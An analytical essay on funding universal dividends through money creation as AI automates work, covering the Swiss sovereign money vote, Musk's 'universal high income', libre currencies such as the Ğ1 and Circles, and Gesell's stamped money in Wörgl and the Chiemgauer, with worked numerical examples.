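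The closest any large country has come to such a dividend was during the pandemic, when the US Treasury sent most adults up to $3,200 in three rounds in 2020 and 2021. The Treasury borrowed the money, but the Federal Reserve was buying government bonds on an even larger scale. The M2 money supply grew by about a quarter in a year, and inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. The monetarist economist Steve Hanke, in an interview with Fortune (2022), attributed the inflation to the surge in money. Other economists give more weight to blocked supply chains and energy prices, but few deny that the extra spending contributed. The payments also showed that a state can pay nearly everyone within weeks.

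### Sovereign money and the Swiss vote

Sovereign money would make payments like these routine by ending money creation by commercial banks, as the Chicago Plan proposed in the 1930s. Swiss campaigners collected enough signatures to put sovereign money to a national vote on 10 June 2018. Under their proposal, only the Swiss National Bank would create money, including the money in current accounts. It would issue new money without debt, either through the federal and cantonal governments or by giving it directly to citizens.

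Campaigners expected five to ten billion francs a year, or roughly 600 to 1,200 francs per resident if it all went to citizens. The Swiss National Bank opposed the plan, and its best argument was that money given away is hard to withdraw. A central bank normally shrinks the money supply by selling the bonds it bought or letting its loans run off, but it gets no bonds or loans in return for money it gives away. The bank also expected politicians to press it for more money once it became a source of public income.

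About 76% of voters rejected the plan, as did every canton. The result is weak evidence of how voters view dividends themselves, because the plan would also have remade the banking system, and the payment to citizens was optional. Two years earlier, a similar share had voted down a universal basic income.

### Dividends through a central bank digital currency

A central bank digital currency is digital money that the public holds as a claim on the central bank, like banknotes. If every resident had an account in it, the state could pay a dividend by adding the same amount to each balance, without using cheques or commercial banks. In 2020 Julia Coronado and Simon Potter, both formerly of the Federal Reserve, proposed a version for recessions. Congress would authorise a fixed amount of special bonds in advance, and in a downturn the Federal Reserve would buy them and credit the proceeds to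 households' digital accounts.

The new accounts would make payment faster but would not change what the new money can buy, though they might change how fast people spend it. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each in the country's digital currency, which expired after about a week if unspent. An issuer could use expiry dates to raise spending in a slump, but in normal times faster spending would reduce what the dividend can buy.

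Digital accounts could also drain deposits from commercial banks, so the European Central Bank plans to cap how many digital euros each person can hold and to pay no interest on them. In the United States, President Trump forbade federal agencies in January 2025 to create a digital dollar.

### Musk's universal high income

In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted that the federal government should respond to unemployment caused by AI with a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by cheque. *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* (Fox Business) quotes the post, in which Musk argued that the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots will raise output by far more than the money supply grows. In June Musk again called for direct Treasury payments and predicted deflation, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in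 AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026).

In July the editor of *The Economist* asked Musk whether taxes on people like him should pay for a universal income. Musk answered that the Treasury can simply issue cheques and "create money in the database" (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, points out that Musk gives no amount, eligibility rules or timetable in any of these statements.

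The attorney Ellen Brown develops the idea further in *The Abundance Paradigm* (Transcend Media Service, 2026). Brown wants the Treasury to issue the money itself, without debt, as it did with Lincoln's greenbacks in the Civil War. Congress would have to change the law, which caps such notes at $300 million, or less than a dollar per resident. Brown also thinks the payments are necessary, because if wages disappear and nothing replaces them, firms will be unable to sell what their machines make.

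The claim about inflation is arithmetically correct if velocity stays constant, but growth in output then determines the size of the cheque. Musk has predicted that the economy will be ten times larger in ten years, or 26% growth a year. If people's money holdings kept pace with output and the state replaced banks as the creator of M2, it could issue about $141,000 per resident in the tenth year, in today's prices, without raising the average price level. If it could issue only base money, the figure would be about $33,000. Either would be a high income today, but output per person would by then be about $960,000.

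Moneywise cites a much lower forecast from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add only 1% to the economy by 2035. That would support one payment of about $690 per resident. The estimate dates from 2024 and assumes that AI will profitably take over only about 5% of tasks, so it is probably too low. But the forecasts vary so widely that a government could not sensibly promise anyone a fixed income based on them.

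The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's government, replied on X that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it. That warning would be fair if the government borrowed the money, but a government that pays in money it creates cannot run out of it and risks inflation instead. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the philosopher Widerquist, who has advocated a basic income for decades, calls Musk's inflation claim possible but wishful, and expects that the state would sooner or later have to tax wealthier people so that they spend less. Widerquist also estimates that a basic income just large enough to end official American poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, which a government could raise in taxes without waiting for automation.

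Timing is the proposal's main weakness. Musk told *The Economist* that money won't matter by 2036, but conceded that people will need it until then and that the transition will be bumpy. The cheques would therefore have to start when workers lose their jobs, which could be years before output has grown enough to match the payments.

The claim also assumes that the velocity of money stays constant. Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* objects that the value of money depends on how much of it people want to hold, as well as on how much exists. People who believe Musk's own forecast, that money will soon be useless and saving unnecessary, will spend what they have, and if they cut their balances in half, prices double.

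Paying dividends with new money also costs the owners of AI companies less than a tax on capital would, because it does not take any of their shares. Musk, the richest of those owners, preferred new money when asked about taxes.

The proposal is most convincing if AI pushes prices down quickly. Falling prices make debts harder to repay, so the Federal Reserve would create money to stop the decline, probably by buying bonds as it did after 2008. Equal payments could also stop it, and people without shares would get their part of the new money at the start.

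### What AI makes abundant

Musk treats output as one quantity, but AI will not multiply everything equally. Software, advice, design and routine paperwork will multiply first because they need only computing power. Manufactured goods could follow if robots become cheap and capable. In The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, the economist Peter Earle expects prices to fall in such areas and to hold steady or rise in others. Manhattan land, human attention and goods prized for their rarity will not become more plentiful.

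To see what happens to people who live on the dividend, suppose that housing, including the land under it, makes up 300 of the small economy's 1,000 units of output, and that nobody can add to it. Machines multiply the output of everything else tenfold, while the labour share drops to 20%. People still spend 30% of their money on housing, whatever it costs. The state issues enough new money to keep the average price level unchanged, a fivefold increase in the money stock, and shares it out equally over ten years. Each person gets a dividend of 2 a year.

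| For each non-owner | Before automation | In the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Income, including the dividend | 6 | 12 |
| Price of goods | 1 | 0.5 |
| Price of housing | 1 | 5 |
| Goods they can buy | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Housing they can buy | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Average prices have not risen, as Musk says. Non-owners can buy four times as many goods but 60% less housing, because owners' incomes have grown much faster and owners outbid them. Without the dividend, non-owners would have 14 units of goods and 0.6 units of housing, so the dividend increases what they can buy by about a fifth.

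The housing supply can grow, and robots that could build cheaply would help a great deal. Briefs' *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall* (2026) cites Realtor.com economists who say the United States is short of 4 to 10 million homes. Much of that shortage comes from rules about what people may build, which a government could loosen. But land close to jobs, good schools or the sea would still be scarce. Musk has said that everyone could afford a penthouse, but penthouses would also be scarce because a building has only one top floor.

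Energy supply is harder to expand than software but easier to expand than land. Robots could build more power stations and solar panels, but permits and grid connections take years. Musk told *The Economist* that electricity and cooling now limit AI outside China slightly more than chips do, and he wants to put data centres in orbit to get around this. Until supply catches up, households and data centres compete for the same electricity, so AI may raise people's power bills before it brings the expected fall in prices.

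For goods that stay scarce, a tax can fund a larger dividend than new money can. In the small economy, spending on housing rises from 300 to 1,500, and the extra 1,200 a year goes to landowners who have built nothing. The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George wanted the state to tax such gains. A tax of half the 1,200 would pay each person 6 a year, three times the dividend from new money.

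## Currencies issued in equal shares by their members

Alberta's government could not pay its dividend because it had no power over banks or currency. People who agree to accept a new currency do not need that power. They can keep their own ledger, credit each member with the same number of new units, and trade in those units alongside dollars or euros. The Ğ1 (pronounced "June") has worked this way since 2017, mostly in France. Circles lets anyone in the world open an account, and its payments would cover about 9% of a member's spending in the long run.

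### Equal creation across people and generations

The Ğ1 follows the Relative Theory of Money, which the French theorist Stéphane Laborde published in 2010. According to Duniter, the project that writes the Ğ1's software, Laborde defines a libre currency as one in which any two members create shares of money of equal value at any given time, and two people who live at different times also create shares of equal value. *Do you trade with your friends* (2019), a study of Ğ1 payments, calls these conditions spatial symmetry and temporal symmetry.

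Bitcoin breaks both, because its new coins go only to miners, who run the computers that maintain its ledger, and because the supply will stop at 21 million, so later generations will have to work for people who already own the coins. Köppelmann and colleagues calculate that if Bitcoin became the world's money, the 2–3% of people who hold it today would own more than 94% of the supply. Miners do spend time and electricity on the network, and Elois, Cgeek and colleagues (2020) argue in *Duniter technical description* that they deserve a reward, but not one paid in newly created money.

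Ordinary money also fails the test, because banks create it for whoever can borrow. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) classifies Laborde's proposal as a form of full-reserve banking, like the Chicago Plan. However, Simons and Fisher wanted the government to create the money, while Laborde wants each person to create an equal share of it.

Giving everyone the same number of units for ever would not meet the second condition. Suppose each member created one unit a year and balances never shrank. After 10 years the average balance would be 10, so the next unit would add a tenth to it. After 100 years the next unit would add only a hundredth. Someone who joined then would create as many units as the founders did, but a much smaller share of the money. Laborde therefore makes the dividend proportional to the average balance:

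UD = c × M / N

UD is each member's universal dividend for the year, M the money stock, N the number of members and c the rate at which the stock grows. In the small economy, with 500 units, 100 people and c at 10%, each person creates 0.5 units in the first year. That raises the stock to 550, so each person creates 0.55 units in the second. The number of units keeps rising, but a year's dividend is always a tenth of the average balance.

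Elois and colleagues therefore describe the dividend as an invariant unit of money, though it is invariant only relative to the amount of money per person. If machines doubled the output of bread, a loaf would cost about half as many dividends as before.

### Choosing the growth rate

Any constant c above zero satisfies both of Laborde's conditions, so its value has to be chosen on other grounds. In an interview in P2P Foundation's *Theoretical Underpinnings of the Duniter G1 project* (2018), Duniter developer Gael explains that setting c at 10% lets a newcomer create the same share of the money as earlier members within 40 years, or half a lifetime.

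Laborde's formula for the annual growth rate of the money stock per person is c = ln(L/2) / (L/2), where L is life expectancy in years. A life expectancy of 80 gives ln(40) / 40, or 9.2%, close to the 10% in use. At 9.2%, the money stock per person multiplies by 40 in 40 years, so an average balance left untouched for that time would end up at a fortieth of the new average.

The formula is flawed because it uses 40 both as a length of time and as a growth factor. Half a lifetime is also 480 months, and putting 480 into the formula gives about 1.3% a month, or 15% a year. Measuring in days gives 24% a year. The result depends on the unit of time, so life expectancy alone cannot determine c.

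The choice of c still matters to members. Someone who starts with nothing and neither earns nor spends would have 39% of the average balance after ten years if c is 5%, 63% if it is 10%, and 86% if it is 20%. But at 20%, retirement savings would fall behind the average twice as fast as at 10%. A rate of about 10% is a reasonable compromise between newcomers and savers, but the theory does not prove it is the right one.

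### How the Ğ1 applies the rule

The Ğ1 pays its dividend daily and uses a modified rule to revalue it every six months:

UD(next) = UD(now) + c² × M / N

Here c is 4.88% per half-year, which compounds to 10% a year. The two rules agree in a settled currency, where the dividend is already c × M / N. Growth at rate c then raises the dividend by c × (c × M / N), which is the second term.

The two rules differ when people join. Under Laborde's simple rule, doubling the membership overnight would halve everyone's dividend. Under the Ğ1's rule the dividend never falls, so existing members lose nothing on the day new ones join, but the money stock grows by more than 10% a year while the currency is young. With a constant membership and no money at the start, it would still be growing by about 14% a year after nine years, and each new member raises that rate.

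The Ğ1 launched on 8 March 2017 with 59 members and now has more than 6,000, according to Duniter's *The Ğ1 currency*. On 7 March 2026 the network wrote the last block of its original ledger, and the next day it paid the first dividend under Duniter version 2. Duniter said it made the change mainly because the old software had become hard to maintain. Attackers could also block the old network by flooding it with traffic, and someone who hacked enough members' accounts might have compromised the whole ledger, because any member's account could potentially add blocks.

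Version 2 runs on Substrate, a widely used toolkit for building blockchains. As Trentesaux (2022) planned in *Duniter v2 with Substrate*, it drops proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for the right to add a block. The monetary rule did not change, so the Duniter code sets the same 4.88% growth rate and revalues members' daily dividend every 182 days. Members also kept their accounts and balances. The developers paid for the work partly with about €55,500 from two crowdfunding campaigns and €35,000 from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition.

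### How Circles applies the rule

Each Circles member can create one unit an hour and loses the right to any unit left unclaimed for two weeks. Every balance shrinks by 7% a year, with a small deduction each day. Companies, apps and AI agents can hold Circles, but Köppelmann and colleagues ask them to use organisation accounts, which cannot create new units.

They work through what this does to three balances over a year in which the holder creates units but does not trade.

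| Balance today | Left after the 7% loss | Created during the year, after losses | Balance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 8,479 | 17,779 |
| 200,000 | 186,000 | 8,479 | 194,479 |
| 120,804 | about 112,350 | about 8,460 | 120,804 |

A balance of 120,804 units loses 24 units a day, the same number its owner creates, so smaller balances grow towards that level and larger ones shrink towards it.

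Köppelmann and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a loss rate of 7%. The American M2 money supply has grown by slightly less than 7% a year since the 1960s, and at 7% a member comes very close to the maximum of 120,804 after creating money for 80 years, about the length of a life. The second reason is weak because a member would also reach 98% of the maximum in 80 years at a 5% loss rate, and more than 99.9% at 10%. Duniter's rate of about 10% is based on the same life expectancy.

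Unusually, every member of Circles issues a separate currency. If Alice trusts Carol, anyone who holds units Carol issued can exchange them one for one for any units Alice holds. Suppose Carol wants to pay Bob 5, and Bob trusts Alice but not Carol. Carol swaps 5 of her own units for 5 that Alice issued, then pays Bob with those. The software does this automatically without asking Alice, who approved such swaps when she marked Carol as trusted. Alice's total has not changed, but she now holds 5 of Carol's units and loses out if other people stop accepting them. The payment fails if Alice has fewer than 5 of her own units and no other route exists.

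This arrangement replaces a central office that admits members, but it makes their shares less equal. Everyone creates the same number of units, but how much those units buy depends on who trusts their issuer. Köppelmann and colleagues show that, once people have exchanged units wherever they can profit, a member's units are worth at least as much as those of anyone who trusts that member. A newcomer with no trust links creates almost 8,800 units in the first year but cannot spend any of them. In the Ğ1, a newcomer cannot create money until five members vouch for them.

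Members of Circles can also form groups that issue a shared currency in exchange for members' personal units. Shops and exchanges can then accept one currency instead of thousands.

### Why growing allowances and shrinking balances are equivalent

Circles keeps the allowance constant and reduces existing balances over time, while the Ğ1 leaves balances unchanged and raises the allowance. Suppose Anna has 1,000 units and Ben has none, and neither trades. A ledger that works like the Ğ1 might give each of them 110 units in the first year and 121 in the second, a rise of 10%. A ledger that works like Circles might divide every balance by 1.1 each year, a loss of 9.1%, and then add 100 units to each.

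| | Rising allowance | Shrinking balances | Ben's share in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Anna 1,000, Ben 0 | Anna 1,000, Ben 0 | 0% |
| After one year | Anna 1,110, Ben 110 | Anna 1,009, Ben 100 | 9.0% |
| After two years | Anna 1,231, Ben 231 | Anna 1,017, Ben 191 | 15.8% |

The two ledgers describe the same economy in different units. Dividing the second column by 1.1 for each year that has passed gives the third. If a loaf always costs 10 in the shrinking ledger, it costs 11 after one year and 12.1 after two in the other, so Ben can buy the same number of loaves in both.

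Gael extends the idea to taxes, arguing that issuing 10% of new money a year is strictly the same as issuing 3% and taxing every account by 7%. This is nearly right, but if the tax goes back to members in equal shares, the equivalent tax is 6.4%.

The equivalence can mislead people about loans. Köppelmann and colleagues describe a borrower who takes 10,000 Circles and repays 10,000 a year later. The loan carries no stated interest, but the lender gains because 10,000 Circles left in an account would have shrunk to 9,300. In a currency with a rising allowance, a lender who charges no interest gets back the same number of units, but each is a smaller share of the money stock. That lender would have to charge about 7.5% to get the same deal. People who move between the two kinds of currency have to convert their debts as well as their prices.

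### How balances converge

Let b be one member's balance and m the average balance, M / N. With a fixed membership and no trade, a balance changes only when the dividend arrives, so it rises by c × m a year. The average rises by c × m a year too. What matters is the ratio between them, x = b / m. If b′, m′ and x′ are the yearly rates of change, then

x′ = b′/m − x × m′/m = c − c × x = c(1 − x)

Someone with more than the average has an x above 1, so x′ is negative and the ratio falls. For someone with less, it rises. The solution is

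x(t) = 1 + (x(0) − 1) × e^(−ct)

| Years without trade, at c = 10% | Starts with ten times the average | Starts with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 0.98 |

In the Ğ1, a member who starts with ten times the average balance never loses a unit. After ten years that member has 17% more units, but the average balance has grown 2.7-fold. Measured relative to the average balance, half of any gap between members closes in about seven years, compared with a little under ten in Circles.

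Trade changes this result considerably. Let s be a member's yearly earnings, excluding the dividend, minus their spending, as a multiple of the average balance. Then x′ = c(1 − x) + s, and the ratio x settles at 1 + s/c. With c at 10%, a member can stay at ten times the average indefinitely by saving nine tenths of an average balance each year.

In the small automated economy, each owner holds about eight times the average balance and can easily maintain it, at a cost of 3.6 a year, or 4% of income. The transfer to non-owners continues for as long as the currency does, but balances never become equal because the owners top theirs up from profits.

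Savers who are not rich also bear this loss. Köppelmann and colleagues defend it with the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's idea that money is a record of what people have contributed to others. They see shrinking money as a record that fades, so that the achievements of past generations still count, but for less each year. However, the rule treats earned and inherited balances alike. A nurse who saves ten average balances for retirement falls to 4.3 after ten years, as does an heir who starts with the same amount. Both can avoid the loss by lending the money or by buying shares or a flat.

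### Ford's democratic money and PoPCoin

In *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2018) derives a similar rule from elections. Ford treats a ballot as a short-lived currency. The government gives every voter one unit, the voter spends it on a candidate, and it is worthless the next day. Ballots are nearly useless for trade, and people start out with very unequal amounts of ordinary money. Ford wants a money that people can use every day and that starts from an equal share for each person.

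The draft connects this to automation more directly than Laborde's theory does. Ford argues that money has always measured the value of scarce things, and that machines and AI are making goods and human labour less scarce. Ford considers a person's time a steadier measure because everyone gets the same amount each day. The draft shares Laborde's two equalities, between people alive now and between generations. Ford adds that corporations and networks of bots should have no share, and that members should govern the currency by democratic vote. The Ğ1 has a technical committee that carries out collective decisions, and its developers hope to write that process into the software later.

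PoPCoin, which Ford designed with Zhang and Basescu, applies these principles in a specific currency. Zhang and colleagues point out that its regular equal payouts put a calculable upper limit on monetary inequality. For example, if the currency shares out a tenth of its stock once a year, everyone has at least a tenth of the average balance immediately after the payment. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, can then be no higher than about 0.9.

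That limit is loose, because money in the automated small economy already has a Gini coefficient of 0.72 and the guarantee would not require any change. A tighter limit needs a larger payment and so a faster loss of value.

### Wealth outside the currency

Advocates of libre currencies often go further and claim that equal creation reduces inequality in general. Elois and colleagues describe the Ğ1 as an experiment that could confirm or refute the theory. In comments on their text, Hugo Trentesaux objects that nobody can refute a mathematical proof, and that the Ğ1 only tests how the theory works in practice. He is right about the proof, but it concerns how members create money, and the broader claim depends on what they do with it afterwards.

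Most wealth is not money. In the small economy, equalizing everyone's balances would give each non-owner a one-time gain of only 4 units and would not change who owns the machines. In the United States, the richest 1% own shares worth more than the whole M2 money supply. Ford's draft paper lists a section on property and ownership, but Ford had written only the first three sections when the draft began to circulate.

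Suppose one of the ten owners, with machines worth 800, sells everything the machines produce for the currency and spends each payment the same day on wages, living costs and more machines. This owner holds no currency overnight, so loses nothing to inflation or a holding charge, but still receives the dividend of 0.5 a year at c = 10% as a member. A statistician who looked only at the ledger would see a balance of zero, the lowest possible, and classify the owner as the poorest member of the community.

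If all ten owners did the same, the dividend would transfer a tiny amount from poor to rich. The ninety non-owners, with 1 unit each at today's prices, would hold all the money, so the average over 100 members would be 0.9 and each member's dividend would be worth 0.09 a year. A non-owner would lose 0.1 on existing money and receive 0.09, a net loss of 0.01. An owner would lose nothing and receive 0.09.

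Real owners would not escape entirely, because they would need to hold some currency to run a business. But Circles and the Ğ1 are voluntary and exist alongside euros and dollars, so owners can easily move their wealth out of them.

One of the four economic freedoms in Laborde's theory is access to resources. Duniter's explanation, as reproduced by the P2P Foundation, is that nobody is free to take all of a resource, such as a water source in a desert, and leave none for others. But the dividend rule cannot enforce that principle. Someone who buys the only well in the desert with Ğ1 can charge every other member for water for as long as the law lets them own it, and the members' dividends would help pay those charges. To enforce the principle, members would need a tax on the well or a rule about who can own it.

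### The defenders' reply about money creation

Defenders answer that the wealth outside the currency came partly from the way conventional money is created. Duniter's *Libre Money, a technical or social concept?* describes the creation of euros as a privilege of a powerful minority that mechanically increases inequality. Köppelmann and colleagues argue more precisely that creditworthy borrowers, who get new money first, can spend it before prices have risen in response. Economists call this the Cantillon effect, after the eighteenth-century writer Richard Cantillon. By this account, some of today's owners bought their machines, shares and land with newly created money that poorer people could not borrow. If everyone created money equally, that advantage would disappear, and wealth would compound more slowly at the top.

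The small economy gives a rough idea of how large the advantage could be. Suppose the owners borrowed the full 450 in bank loans at 5% and bought machines that earn 10%. They would gain 22.5 a year. The banks' owners would gain up to another 13.5 from the difference between loan and deposit rates. The total would be up to 36 a year, compared with the 400 in wages that workers lost to automation.

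It becomes more significant over decades. If the owners reinvested the 36 every year at 10%, after 20 years they would own machines worth about 2,060, a quarter of all the machines. The defenders therefore have a point about how ownership became so concentrated. Their point is weaker for automation, because owners who already have the machines receive 800 a year in profits and can buy the next ones without borrowing.

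Creating money in equal shares would not end lending, either. Köppelmann and colleagues expect banks in a Circles economy to lend out depositors' money and to compete for deposits by paying higher interest. The part of a bank's profit that comes from creating money would then go to depositors. In the automated small economy, the ten owners hold 410 of the 500 units of money, so they would receive 82% of that profit if everyone deposited their money.

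As under the Chicago Plan, lenders could also create substitutes for the money. A bank with 100 Circles could issue promises to pay 1,000, and the Circles software could not prevent this because the promises would exist only in the bank's own accounts. Members could refuse to accept such promises, or a government could ban them.

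## Fees on holding and transferring money

Circles takes 7% a year from every balance so that newcomers can catch up with older members. Silvio Gesell, the German merchant whose idea Alberta used for its stamped certificates, wanted such a charge to do more. After living through a depression in Argentina in the 1890s, he came to believe that it would abolish interest and the income people get merely from owning things. If he was right, the charge would reduce machine owners' profits as well as their cash.

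### Gesell's argument

Gesell (1958) begins *The Natural Economic Order*, first published in German in 1916, with the difference in how well goods and money keep. Potatoes rot, iron rusts, and storing either costs money, while a gold coin or banknote keeps indefinitely at almost no cost. If a farmer and a merchant with cash can't agree on a price, the farmer loses a little every day and the merchant loses almost nothing, so the merchant can wait until the farmer gives in.

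Gesell calls what the merchant gains this way "basic interest" and compares it to the tolls of medieval robber barons. Basic interest has an upper limit, because people who find it too high will barter, make things for themselves, or pay one another with written promises.

He extends the argument to houses and factories. Nobody will put money into a factory that earns less than the money could earn in interest, so builders stop while factories are still scarce enough to earn that much. On this view, profits from machines persist because people can withhold money until they are offered interest.

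Gesell's remedy is money that loses value over time, as goods do. Someone who loses 5% a year by keeping a note would rather lend it without interest. With interest-free loans available, people would keep building capital until it was so plentiful that it earned its owners nothing.

### A stamped note over one year

Gesell's $100 note has 52 dated spaces. Every Wednesday, whoever holds it must stick on a ten-cent stamp from the post office, or the note loses ten cents in value. At the end of the year, the holder swaps the fully stamped note for a fresh one.

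At 10 cents per $100 each Wednesday, the stamps cost $5.20 for anyone who keeps a $100 note all year. Someone who gets $100 every four weeks and spends $25 of it each week pays for stamps on $100, $75, $50 and $25 on successive Wednesdays, a total of 25 cents. Over the year that is $3.25 on an income of $1,300. A shopkeeper who passes the note on before Wednesday pays nothing.

Issuers who copied the idea chose much higher charges.

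| Stamps paid on 100 units after | Gesell, 0.1% a week | Wörgl, 1% a month | American towns, 2% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.30 | 3 | 26 |
| 6 months | 2.60 | 6 | 52 |
| 12 months | 5.20 | 12 | 104 |

American towns issued stamped notes in 1933, when banks had stopped paying out deposits and people were hoarding cash, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Stamp Scrip* (2008). At 2% a week, the stamps paid off the whole note within a year, while Alberta's were meant to do so in two years. Towns were therefore using the notes to raise money from their residents. Most of the towns' schemes ended within a year.

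Gesell did not propose a dividend from the stamps. He called their revenue an accidental by-product and left its use to be set by law. In the small economy, his 5.2% fee would raise 26 a year, or 0.26 per person.

### Wörgl, 1932–33

The best-known trial took place in Wörgl, an Austrian railway town of 4,300 people. In mid-1932 about 350 of them were out of work. Residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in unpaid taxes, and the town owed 1.3 million to a savings bank in Innsbruck. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, had read Gesell and persuaded the council to issue its own notes.

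The town printed 32,000 schillings' worth of notes. Before putting notes into circulation, it had to deposit an equal sum in ordinary schillings at the local Raiffeisen bank, which lent the money out at 6%. Anyone could swap notes for schillings there for a 2% fee. The town paid its relief workers entirely in notes and its regular staff half in notes, later three quarters. It also accepted the notes for local taxes.

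Ottacher (2007), in *Der Welt ein Zeichen geben*, puts the average amount in circulation at only 5,490 schillings and calculates that the notes passed through the town treasury about 36 times a year. The town spent roughly 100,000 schillings on public works in 1932 and 80,000 in 1933, partly from relief grants and a loan from the province. Workers asphalted streets, laid sewers, and built a concrete bridge and a ski jump.

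Supporters usually claim that unemployment in Wörgl fell by 25% while Austria's rose by 19%. The first figure comes from Fritz Schwarz, a Swiss follower of Gesell. Ottacher reports that Schwarz left out people who lost their jobs in Wörgl during 1933, and that including them reduces the fall to between 11% and 16%. The 19% also looks too high, since Ottacher gives national totals of 557,000 unemployed in 1932 and 598,000 in 1933, a 7% rise. The town hired up to 60 people for the works, about 17% of the original 350 unemployed, so those jobs alone could account for the corrected fall.

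Holders paid only 679 schillings for stamps during the trial, less than half a percent of what the public works cost. They avoided the charge by paying their taxes before the month ended, and a few paid in advance. The charge therefore mattered as an incentive to pay overdue taxes, which let the town spend the same notes again. Alfred Hornung, an Austrian critic who studied the scheme in 1934, argued that it depended on those unpaid taxes. By the mayor's figures, which no independent accountant checked, residents cleared about two thirds of them within a year, so this source of demand for the notes would probably have ended in the second year.

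Jeremy September's *A sustainable miracle?* (2026) raises another doubt. By one contemporary count, people cashed in 34,500 schillings' worth of notes in nine months, although the bank account behind them held about 12,000. The average stock of notes therefore went back to the bank six times. A municipal secretary recalled that staff took their pay straight downstairs to the bank and swapped it, despite the fee. The town presumably refilled the account whenever it reissued notes, but it was short of schillings. September's higher figure of 66,300 is probably an overestimate, because it treats 1,326 schillings of income as coming entirely from the 2% fee, whereas Ottacher's breakdown includes notes sold to collectors. The daily records no longer exist, so nobody is likely to settle the question.

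The Wörgl experiment did not confirm Gesell's main claim either, because interest rates there did not fall. Ottacher attributes this to the small area where the notes circulated. The town's debt to Innsbruck also stayed much the same.

The central bank learned of the plan from a newspaper ten days before the first notes went out, and the finance ministry ordered the province to stop it. The district authority refused, calling the plan a commendable attempt to relieve hardship. It banned the notes only in January 1933, under a law that gave the central bank the sole right to issue anything that could circulate as money. Wörgl kept using them while it appealed. Neighbouring Kirchbichl had already joined, and in June Unterguggenberger addressed 170 other mayors in Vienna. Under threat of police action, Wörgl withdrew the last notes by 15 September. Austria's administrative court upheld the ban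 in November, ruling only on whether the notes were legal.

Kuhn (2007), in *Das Wörgler Freigeldexperiment 1932/33*, admires the trial but thinks its success depended on an unusual mayor, a desperate town and quick results. Wörgl is decent evidence that extra spending helps a place with idle workers and falling prices, but weak evidence that it would help in an automated economy, where machines would keep people out of work no matter how fast money circulated.

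### The Chiemgauer

The Chiemgauer, a local currency in southern Bavaria, began in 2003 as a school project led by the economics teacher Christian Gelleri. One Chiemgauer costs one euro, and the vouchers originally lost 2% of their value each quarter. Shops pay a fee of about 5% to exchange vouchers for euros, and most of the fee goes to local clubs and charities.

In the early 2010s about half a million Chiemgauer were in circulation and members spent roughly 6 million a year, so an average unit changed hands about twelve times a year. Euros change hands several times more slowly, but this comparison overstates the difference because members keep their savings in euros, and because Chiemgauer turnover includes payments between firms, which the euro measure (V in MV = PY) excludes.

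An 8% yearly charge on half a million Chiemgauer raises about €40,000, or 8 cents for each of the roughly half a million people in the region. Gesell's charge works as a stimulus when people hold very little of the money, which leaves little revenue for a dividend.

### Where the owners' money would go

John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory*, thought the idea behind stamped money was sound but that Gesell had overlooked the substitutes for money. People like holding money because they can use it at any moment, and many other assets share that advantage to a lesser degree. If stamping took it away from notes, Keynes wrote, "a long series of substitutes would step into their shoes", including bank deposits, foreign money, jewellery and gold.

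Economists became interested in Gesell again when interest rates approached zero, because a charge on holding money could let central banks cut rates further (Ilgmann 2011, *Silvio Gesell*). When the European Central Bank charged banks up to 0.5% a year on their reserves, most banks did not pass the charge on to small savers, who could have switched to banknotes.

Machine owners have better options than holding banknotes. Shares pay dividends and cost almost nothing to store, and foreign money is nearly as easy to spend as local money. Computing capacity is a poorer store of value because chips go out of date within a few years. But many firms need computing, so they might accept prepaid claims on data-centre time from one another almost like cash.

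In the automated small economy, the ten owners hold 410 of the 500 units of money. If each of them cuts their balance from 41 to 10 and keeps the rest in shares and dollars, the issuer has to withdraw 310 units to stop prices rising. Gesell's charge then raises 9.9 units a year instead of 26. The ninety non-owners hold 47% of the remaining money, up from 18%, so they pay nearly half of the charge. Each non-owner's net gain falls from 0.21 units a year to 0.05.

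Gesell wanted people to stop hoarding cash and build things, and he expected each new factory to earn a little less than the one before. That is reasonable as long as factories need workers, because a second factory adds less if the same hundred people have to run both. But if machines run themselves, a second factory can produce as much as the first and earn its owner the same return. Full automation could therefore prevent the fall in profits that Gesell predicted, at least until land or electricity ran short.

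Gesell foresaw that people would buy land to escape a fee on holding money, bidding up its price because nobody can make more of it. He proposed that the state buy all the land, lease it to the highest bidders and divide the rent among mothers according to how many children they had. Swiss mothers would have received about 60 francs a month per child. Gesell's motive was partly eugenic, since he thought financially independent women would choose better fathers, but a state could just as well share the rent equally among everyone.

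The state would buy the land with bonds, and the rent would first have to cover the interest on them. Gesell relied on his new money to bring that interest down towards zero, so the land reform depends on the money reform working. The land reform also leaves shares, foreign money and data centres in private hands.

### A charge on payments

One advantage of charging transfers instead of holdings is that people who spend their money immediately still pay the charge, because it is taken when they receive the money. *Relationship-Anchored Money*, an anonymous 2026 proposal that had no working software when it appeared, sets the charge at 20% of every payment into a personal wallet. All the proceeds go in equal shares to participants who have proved they are unique people, and these payouts are exempt.

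If the small economy's entire yearly income of 1,000 goes into personal wallets in the new currency, the charge raises 200, or 2 per person. That is nearly eight times what Gesell's charge would raise.

| Income per year | No charge | 20% charge on all income | Owners leave half their profits in their firms | Owners take their profits in another currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend per person | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
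| Non-owner | 2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2 |
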